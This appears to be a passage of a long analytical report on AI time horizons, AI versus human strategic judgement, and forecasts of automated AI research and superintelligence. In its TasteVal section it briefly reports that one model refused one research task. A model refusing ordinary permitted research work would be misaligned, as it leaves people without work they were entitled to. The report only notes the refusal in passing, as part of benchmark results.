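If no tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon barely changes, which fits Naam's claim, and the October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But the 50% horizon doubles every five months, not far from the 3.6 months on METR's tests. The gap in growth rate between these data and METR's tests is therefore large at 80% success and small at 50%.

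Impossible tasks would help to explain the difference, because they put a fixed limit on the success rate, and an 80% horizon is much closer to that limit than a 50% horizon is. Probably fewer than 20% of tasks are impossible, since agents already succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks, but even a 10% share would halve the doubling time of the 80% horizon. Agents may also fail some tasks because they lack information that a colleague could have supplied. Those failures belong in the comparison, because a person doing the job would have asked for it.

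The 80% figures are also fragile because all four of OpenAI's success rates are below 50%, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data to reach 80%. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. At 37%, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

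The data therefore support a large gap between time horizons on METR's tasks and in OpenAI's own work. At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours on METR's tasks, 18 times the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's work. The evidence for a gap in growth rate is weaker. With only seven months of records from one company, that gap could be anywhere from very small to severe. If the trend in METR's tests continues, the 50% horizon there would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. In OpenAI's work, it would reach that length in mid-2028 if a fifth of the tasks were impossible and in 2029 if none were. The 80% horizon in OpenAI's work would reach it in 2030 and 2041 under the same two assumptions.

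## How AI decisions compare with those of human strategists

Time horizons are a poor guide to how well AI makes strategic decisions, because the time such a decision takes has little to do with how hard it is to get right. A board can decide in an afternoon to enter a new market, and the choice may still be its hardest in a decade. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes strategic decisions as choices among long-term courses of action that can determine how well a firm performs. The stakes are high, the problem has no agreed structure, and feedback is late and noisy. Researchers therefore have to compare AI's strategic judgements directly with people's.

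### Three standards for surpassing people

AI could make better decisions than a typical professional, the best experts, or people using AI. Chess programs passed these three levels at very different times.

In 1967, the chess program Mac Hack entered human tournaments and played like an ordinary amateur. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from amateur level to beating the champion, and nine of those years came after the first tournament win against a grandmaster. The comparable step in Go took five months. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

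Eight years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still improve on what a chess program did alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Programs later became so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

For a company that already uses AI, the most important comparison is between AI alone and human-AI teams, because it shows whether a person should still make the final decision. A manager can always accept the AI's advice, so a team does worse than the AI alone only when people overrule decisions that were better than their own.

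### What games have that strategy lacks

A chess or Go program can improve by playing millions of games against itself because the rules are fixed and determine who wins. A company cannot enter the same market a million times, and its competitors are not limited to a fixed set of moves. People also disagree about what counts as winning. A strategy that maximises profit over three years may make a company less likely to survive the next thirty.

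Even if researchers agreed on a score, they would have too few results to learn from. Suppose one strategist's decisions succeed 55% of the time and another's 50%. A researcher would need about 1,560 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A chess program can play that many fast games in a day, while a chief executive may make a few dozen major decisions in a career.

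Finance shows how much the type of problem matters. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2020 figure that algorithms make over 78% of trading decisions. Traders work with numbers and learn quickly whether they made money, whereas strategists work mostly with news, market reports and other text. Language models can now read the text, but feedback on strategic decisions is still slow.

### Business plans and live ventures

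In the 2024 paper, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim compared AI with entrepreneurs and investors. For one study, they took ten business plans at random from applications to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, produced its own version of each. Investors were at least as interested in its plans as in those of the entrepreneurs the accelerator had accepted.

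The other study compared a language model's ratings of plans in a start-up competition with those of experienced investors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) later gave the correlation as 0.52. It also identified the main weakness of this kind of evidence, which is that agreement doesn't show that either side is right. A model and an investor who both fall for a fluent pitch will agree and both be wrong. The first study has the same problem, because it measured investors' interest and not what became of the businesses.

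The 2026 study avoided this by waiting for real outcomes. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the result. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, which the researchers turned into a ranking by predicted funds raised. They gave the same information to 346 managers, recruited online, and to three investors with MBAs, who worked under supervision without any technology.

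The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated 0.74 with the actual one, and several other models exceeded 0.60. The human forecasters' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Thirty projects form 435 pairs, and the best model put about 344 of them in the right order. The strongest human forecaster ordered about 261 correctly, and coin flips would average 218.

Part of the advantage may come from consistency. People often give different answers to the same question on different days, which makes even good judgement less accurate. Suppose a forecaster's judgement would correlate 0.60 with outcomes if it were free of noise, but half the variance in the forecaster's answers is random noise. The correlation falls to 0.42 (0.60 times the square root of one half). A model with the same underlying judgement but no noise would stay at 0.60.

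The result is strong evidence that AI can beat typical professionals at this task, but much weaker evidence that it can beat the best experts, since there were just three investors and none was chosen for an exceptional record. With only thirty projects, a standard approximation gives the 0.74 a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.9. The 0.74 also probably overstates how well that model would do next time, because it was picked as the best of many after the results were known. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since several models passed 0.60.

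The task also suited language models. Kickstarter funding depends on whether a description appeals to a crowd, and models have learned from text how people respond to descriptions. The study tested one part of strategy, judging options that someone else had produced. The forecasters did not have to invent a venture, outwit a competitor or revise a plan when something went wrong. A project that raises a lot of money can also still fail.

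### Why human-AI teams did not help

No combination of people and models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Adding a weak source of information can do more harm than good unless that source gets very little weight.

Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.74 with outcomes, a person's correlate 0.25, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two with equal weight gives a correlation of 0.64, well below the model's 0.74. Ideal weights would raise it only to 0.75, and nobody knows those weights in advance. Even for the best person in the study, whose scores correlate 0.45, the equal-weight average gives 0.73, slightly below the model alone.

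Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde present the hybrid teams as a test of aggregation, so the result may not apply to a manager who questions a model, gives it private information and checks its reasoning. Other experiments they cite suggest that working with a model in this way does not automatically help either. Kanis and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but did not necessarily improve their predictions, especially when time was short. Camuffo and colleagues (2026) found that the design of the AI tool affected whether people evaluated its advice critically or just accepted it.

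### Forecasting events and running simulated businesses

Superforecasters, people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, provide a tougher human standard. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with language models on ForecastBench, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

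In October 2025, the institute gave superforecasters a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, where lower is better. Models had already passed the general public. A linear extrapolation of their improvement had them matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It would not be surprising if AI had caught up by now, though a straight line through two years of scores is weak evidence for any particular date.

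The combined forecasts of several language models rivalled those of a human forecasting crowd in a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, cited by Csaszar and colleagues. Averaging helped there but not on Kickstarter, which makes sense if the models in the 2024 study were about equally good and made different mistakes.

A forecast is only one input to a decision. Someone running a business also has to make the decision and live with the consequences. In Vending-Bench, a simulation Backlund and Petersson published in early 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than today's, ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with about $840. But Claude's worst run finished below $500, and every model had runs that went badly wrong,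 for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery date.

Only one human played, so we can't conclude from those numbers that AI runs a business better than people do. The average of five runs can also mislead, because an owner with a single shop gets only one run, which may turn out worse than the average.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde point out another limit of simulations when they discuss a 2026 study by Allen and McDonald. The designer of a simulation decides in advance which choices succeed, so a player who works out the designer's rules can win without being able to foresee how a real market will develop.

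### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers make decisions like a strategist's, on a smaller scale. They have a limited budget and must choose among many possible experiments without being certain which will produce useful results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, a model or a human expert acts as the researcher, who describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. The researcher has 120 hours in total and can use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, paid them to study the field first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

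A model's score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. (Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, so its figure covers the other seven, but leaving that task out for everyone made little difference.)

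This is a higher standard than the Kickstarter managers set, although "best expert" here means the best of about three people per task. The experts were still better at checking whether a gain was real. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to confirm a gain.

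The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, which strategy does not. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, so models had to work out their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts were never tested without the score, so their results might also have fallen by half.

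### Judging work that nobody can score automatically

Models do worse when the answer depends on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, where the right answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so the model's advantage over chance is small.

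In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' post describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure", so the failure doesn't mean there has been no progress. Models also fell short of people on the other judgement task, which was scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 in September.

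Similar weaknesses appeared in longer work. In June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

### Why these results can all be true

The studies differ in what decided the right answer:

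| Decision | What decided the answer | How AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking Kickstarter projects | Money raised | Better than managers and three investors |
| Designing experiments | A score on unseen data | Better than the best of about three experts |
| Choosing between research proposals | Researchers' preferences | Worse than researchers |
| Designing evaluations | METR staff's opinion | No useful designs |

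AI did best when events or a program determined the correct answer, and worst when people decided it. One explanation, which may also apply to the gap between tests and real work, is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. The multipliers fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, which fits this explanation.

The comparison may also be unfair to AI. When experts' opinions count as the right answers, a model can at best match the experts, and it loses marks wherever it is right and they are wrong. If the Kickstarter study had scored models by how well they agreed with the managers, the most accurate model might have scored poorly, since even the best human forecaster put about two pairs in five in the wrong order. Nobody knows yet which of the safety proposals in *TASTE* would lead to good research.

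The objection is weaker against METR's test of evaluation design. METR's staff build and use evaluations, so they are well placed to judge whether a design would be useful to them. They may occasionally overlook a good unusual idea, but this seems unlikely to explain why they found none.

The decisions also differ in how much the decision-maker has to create. The Kickstarter forecasters chose between finished proposals. The researchers in TasteVal received the problem and a measure of success, and had to work out the steps in between. A person designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and much of strategy similarly involves choosing the question as well as the answer. TasteVal deliberately leaves out the choice of problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that this part of research taste may improve more slowly.

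### Will strategy stay human?

Some scholars of strategy think a strategist's most important work is to form a theory that other people do not share. The Wright brothers are a standard example. Flying machines had a record of failure in 1900, and someone who extrapolated from it would have given up, but the brothers had a theory of what an aircraft needed and tested it. Csaszar and colleagues explain that, on this view, a language model trained to predict the next word from past text may reproduce conventional strategies and be poor at forming new causal theories.

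TasteVal offers some support. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to label 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. They also found no new components in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' solutions contained none either. Of the human solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Invention is rare among people too, and a 40-hour task may be a poor test of it.

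An AI trained on past data can, in principle, still produce new ideas. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000, and the move helped it win. It had learned the move's value by playing against itself. The example also supports the sceptics, because AlphaGo could easily test unusual ideas against fixed rules, which a company cannot do.

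Irreducible uncertainty, another argument made for human strategists, limits them as much as AI and gives neither an advantage. A restaurant owner in 2019 could not have predicted what would happen in 2020, however much data they had, and more intelligence would not have helped much. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite Philip Tetlock's finding that even experienced experts often forecast no better than chance.

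People may have an advantage where confidence in a decision helps it succeed. A founder who is convinced of a plan can persuade investors and employees to join, and their support can make the plan work. If the founder had believed a correct forecast that the plan would probably fail, that might have prevented it from succeeding. Still, persuasion and commitment are separate from judgement, so a company could let an AI choose the plan and a person lead it.

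A more practical obstacle is that a general model lacks private information, such as whether a company's best engineer is about to leave or which supplier is unreliable. Managers can put much of this into documents for the model, but they may not think to write down what everyone in the building knows. This gives people a reason to stay involved even if the model reasons better than they do, and their private knowledge is the most likely reason a human-AI team would beat AI alone.

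If AI surpasses human strategists, companies may not become more profitable, because a forecast that every competitor can buy gives none of them an advantage. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde expect the advantage to shift to things competitors cannot buy, such as private data, an unusual framing of the problem and the ability to act quickly. A study of company profits could therefore find no effect from AI even if AI made much better decisions than people.

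### Does decision quality have a growth curve?

The evidence on strategy itself does not establish a trend in AI performance. The Kickstarter study tested many models on one set of projects, so it ranks them but cannot show how fast they improve. METR's two grades for evaluation design, given a year apart, show improvement but not how fast it is, because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

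TasteVal comes closest to a growth curve for judgement, and it gives three different ones:

- The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), which looks like a sharp acceleration.
- The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change in pace.
- The error in models' predictions of how experiments would turn out fell along an S-curve towards a floor set by random variation. Models had closed about half the gap, and the curve would reach 90% in October 2030.

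The first two curves come from the same runs but can differ because progress within a run usually slows down. Suppose an expert gets 80% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and takes another 30 hours to reach it. A model that takes 40 hours to reach the 80% mark has a compute multiplier of 0.25. If the next model matches the expert's final score in 40 hours, its multiplier is 1, so the multiplier has quadrupled while the result has improved by a quarter. Some of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from models reaching the part of the curve where small improvements take a lot of compute.

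Which curve to use depends on the purpose. A company short of chips cares about the compute multiplier, because doubling it is like doubling the time available on the same hardware. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that choosing experiments better would be enough by itself to produce runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes a trend less than a year old will continue.

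For strategy, the curve with a floor may be the better guide, because luck limits how accurate any forecast can be. If information available at the time explains a share s of the variation in outcomes, the correlation between any forecaster's predictions and those outcomes cannot exceed the square root of s on average. A correlation of 0.74 implies that at least about 55% of the variation in the Kickstarter ranking was predictable. If the true share were 72%, the limit would be 0.85, and even a far more capable model could not exceed it. AI could overtake human strategists and then improve very little at strategy, while its time horizon on software tasks kept doubling.

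AI could also gain by considering more options. Suppose possible strategies vary in value along a bell curve, and a decision-maker picks the one that looks best. The expected value of the choice, in standard deviations above the average option, is

value = r·m(n)

Here r is the correlation between the decision-maker's judgements and the true values, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

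| Options considered | r = 0.45 (best person on Kickstarter) | r = 0.74 (best model) | r = 0.85 (assumed limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

An AI model that judges 1,000 options does better than one at the limit of accuracy that judges ten. But each thousandfold increase in options adds less than the one before, because m(n) grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n. In this mathematical model, if the number of options grew exponentially, the quality of the decision would rise at a slowing rate. The number would have to grow super-exponentially for quality to rise at a steady pace. The gains would be smaller still if the options resembled one another, and Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim noticed that GPT-4 began to repeat itself when they asked for many scenarios.

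## Why uncertainty about the curve undermines long-range prediction

Nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at strategy. To predict when AI will overtake human strategists, forecasters therefore have to extrapolate from a trend in something easier to measure, usually time horizons on software tasks. Even for software, a modest difference in the assumed doubling time shifts the predicted date by several years. Predictions about strategy also face problems that a more accurate curve would not solve.

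### How long until a given time horizon?

If the doubling time is constant,

time to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present level)

Suppose the present time horizon is 16 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. At METR's original pace of 7 months per doubling, reaching the target takes 49 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the pace Faisal reports from METR's November results, it takes 25 months. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching the target takes 19 months.

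| Target | 7 months per doubling | 3.6 months per doubling | 3.6 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 24 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 49 months | 25 months | 19 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 72 months | 37 months | 24 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The starting point was already out of date by November, when GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, and none of the three patterns is guaranteed to last.

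Making the target ten times longer adds 23 months at the slow pace, 12 at the faster pace and only 5 on the accelerating curve. Someone who expects steady growth therefore needs to define the target more precisely than someone who expects strong acceleration.

An error in the level of the time horizon shifts every predicted date by the same amount, so it matters less than an error in the growth rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found amounts to a shift of about four months. Moving from 50% to 80% reliability takes about two doublings, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which at that pace is about seven months.

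The effect of an error in the doubling time, by contrast, grows with every doubling. The two steady trends differ threefold after one year and about 270-fold after five. By then, starting from 16 hours, the slow trend would reach about three years of work and the fast one more than 800 years.

### Why strategy is harder to date than software

Even a forecaster who knew the exact curve would need a threshold, and nobody knows what time horizon or benchmark score would mean that AI can out-strategise people. Choosing a threshold is difficult even for programming, which time horizons measure directly. In a critique of *AI 2027*, titotal pointed out that one of the scenario's forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while another thought six weeks would be enough. In working hours, the longer horizon is about 80 times the shorter one. Getting from six weeks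 to ten years would take 44 months at the slow pace and 23 at the fast one.

The AI Futures Project has since changed its target more than once. Its main milestone is now the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, because they were more confident about what speed-up full automation would imply. Kokotajlo estimated that it would be 20-fold. Nobody tracks a comparable quantity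 for strategy.

More data on the curve won't settle disagreements about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are poor evidence of progress towards it, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize.

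The time horizon may also stop being a useful measure before it reaches a year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra argues that most year-long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks, which a manager can divide among people who work in parallel. An hour of debugging can't be divided this way. If nearly all long projects are like this, AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by splitting them up, and the time horizon in human working hours would rise sharply. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project. Strategy probably depends on such understanding more than most work does, since a choice of market also affects prices, hiring and investment.

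Strategic decisions also take years to prove right or wrong. Suppose a company enters a market on an AI model's advice and judges the result three years later. Time horizons will have doubled about five times at the slow pace and about ten times at the fast one, so current models' time horizons would be between 35 and 1,000 times longer than that of the model being judged. If the old model gave bad advice, that would be little evidence about its successors. Researchers can get quicker answers by choosing decisions that resolve within weeks, as the Kickstarter study did, but a board's most important decisions rarely resolve that quickly. Testing a current model on famous old decisions avoids the wait, but the model has probably read how they turned out.

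A strategist's success depends on what rivals do, and rivals will be using AI too. If two competitors' models improve along the same exponential curve and one is always a few months behind, the ratio between their time horizons is constant:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The shape of the curve also affects whether a small lead stays small. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the best Chinese models about four months behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though it said the true gap was probably larger. A four-month lag gives the leader a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the follower's at the slow pace and 2.2 times as long at the fast one. On the accelerating curve, the same lag makes the leader's time horizon twice as long at the start and nearly 7 times as long two years later.

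The gaps between real competitors change over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, admits having written off Google DeepMind as a leading developer before its newest Gemini models caught up. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, ran 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies, and teams often reached the most powerful form of AI at the same time. The game's rules affect how often that happens, so the game illustrates the possibility of a tie but is not good evidence of how likely one is.

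Finally, some outcomes are unpredictable for any mind, human or artificial. In many systems, small errors in a forecaster's information grow until the forecast is worthless. If the error doubles at a steady rate,

useful range of the forecast = error's doubling time × log2(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

This is the same formula as for arrival times. If errors in a market forecast double every month, information a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by only ten months. An AI whose precision improved exponentially would extend its forecasting range by the same few months each year.

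### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, often because they chose the wrong growth rate. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated METR's trend to software tasks that take a person a month (167 hours). Their 80% interval for the first AI with that time horizon ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They added that it could come as early as the start of 2027 if the faster pace of 2024–2025 continued.

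From GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, AI would reach that target in mid-2027 at the current pace or early 2028 at the old one. The main interval will therefore probably prove too late unless the doubling time lengthens to at least nine months. The date based on the faster pace now looks slightly too early, but closer than the interval. That date fell well outside the interval, which was reliable only if the longer trend continued.

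In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt assumed a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that AI would take four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. Replacing 170 days with METR's latest figure of about 110 shortens this to 2.6 years. ryan_greenblatt had little confidence in the four-year extrapolation, because compute growth might slow down by the end of it, which would delay the date, and super-exponential growth was also plausible, which would bring the date forward.

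In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. After Claude Opus 4.6's result in February, her blog, Planned Obsolescence, called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is well above the January median but far below the February guess. The correction seems to have gone too far, although the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

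*AI 2027* used a more ambitious model that could go wrong in more ways. The forecasters kept defending the super-exponential curve that titotal had criticised, but they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic had raised, plus a few the forecasters had found themselves, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

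Later data have not settled whether the super-exponential assumption was right. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks either accurate or far too fast, depending on which version is used. Even the good match is weak evidence for acceleration, because exponential and super-exponential curves stay close together for the first few doublings.

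The group later revised its forecasts in both directions. Its December model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. A major reason was its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's newer measurements implied a shorter doubling time.

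METR then assessed Anthropic, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from the assessment that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. METR had credited AI with about 80% of a doubling, and 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. In December, the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress.

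### What to conclude from a 4% surprise

A surprise like this should reduce confidence in the model, although events with a probability of 4% do happen. Suppose someone was 80% sure that a model was sound, and thought the observed result had a 30% chance of occurring if it was not. If the model gave that result a 4% chance, that person should now be only about 35% sure that the model is sound.

The November update responded mainly by moving its dates earlier. All its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

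Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, as an exponential, gives mid-2028.

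The close agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods rely heavily on a short record from one company. Agreement did not make the August forecast reliable either. At the time, Kokotajlo noticed that extrapolations from time horizons, programmers' speed-up and revenue all gave basically the same date for an automated coder, which made him somewhat more confident.

Another of the November methods returns to the group's full model and keeps only the simulated futures in which AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. But very few simulations passed this filter, so the result comes from the model's most extreme runs, where a mistake in its equations could matter most. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold, the predicted dates became later. They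 reached no strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

The measurement could be wrong instead. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to extra compute and thinks that staff overstate how much AI helps them. In the model Tadepalli uses, a sevenfold speed-up of research labour implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI's survey of its own researchers implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, although it compared current models with the older GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If Tadepalli is right, the August forecast was less wrong than it seemed, and the November update was too large.

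### Why one median is 2027 and another is 2040

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo compared their views. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Full automation is presumably a broader milestone than automating AI research, which would account for some of the gap between the dates.

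The rest comes mostly from the question of whether AI can keep improving its own software at an accelerating pace with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this is not a huge difference and that the world needs a plan either way.

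A moderate difference in probability can produce a large difference in median dates if the outcome is likely to come either very soon or much later. Suppose full automation arrives between 2027 and 2029 if the fast route works, and between 2030 and 2059 if it fails, with every date within each range equally likely.

| Chance that the fast route works | Median date |
|---|---|
| 55% | 2029 |
| 45% | 2032 |
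| 20% | 2041 |

If the probability of the fast route drops from 55% to 45%, the median moves by three years. Medians of this kind exaggerate disagreements and can make a small change of mind look large. A planner would learn more from the probability of the fast route than from either median.

Some forecasters have changed their predictions substantially. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes moving within months from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" or later to expecting it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suspects that many people are only now revising their forecasts in ways that earlier evidence already justified.

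### Acting without knowing the curve

In the dispute over *AI 2027*, titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on models with so little support. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, is an expensive investment that pays off over decades, and ignoring AI when deciding whether to enroll because its future is speculative amounts to assuming that it will not disrupt legal work soon. Lifland is right that people need some forecast, but that only justifies using rough probabilities, not trusting a model's exact date.

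Suppose a planner assigns a 30% probability to doublings every 7 months, 50% to doublings every 3.6 months, and 20% to the accelerating curve. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours, the chance that it has reached a work-year is 20% by month 20, 70% by month 26, and 100% by month 49. The weighted average is month 31, but none of the three curves reaches a work-year in that month. The planner should therefore keep the separate dates and their probabilities rather than plan for the average.

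New data can eventually show which curve is right, but possibly too late for anyone to use the answer. After a year, the three curves predict time horizons of about 50, 160 and 230 hours. With the usual error of about a factor of two either way, a measurement of 160 hours would be strong evidence against the slow curve but could not distinguish between the other two. By month 18, those two would differ by a factor of three, at about 510 and 1,530 hours, but the accelerating curve would then be less than a month from reaching a work-year.

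Scoring works best when forecasters publish probabilities in advance. Kokotajlo's forecast showed how surprising the November result was, which a median alone could not have done. It also helps to score more than one measure. Participants in a forecasting survey expected a top score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Whether forecasters appear to have expected too much or too little of AI therefore depends on which measure you check.

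Forecasts such as "AI will surpass human strategists by 2029" should be stated conditionally because they combine several claims supported by different evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Davidson sees METR's findings as strong evidence for an earlier date and moderate evidence for the acceleration. Tadepalli adds that the findings provide no evidence about whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon match experts in other fields, where suitable data may be scarce.

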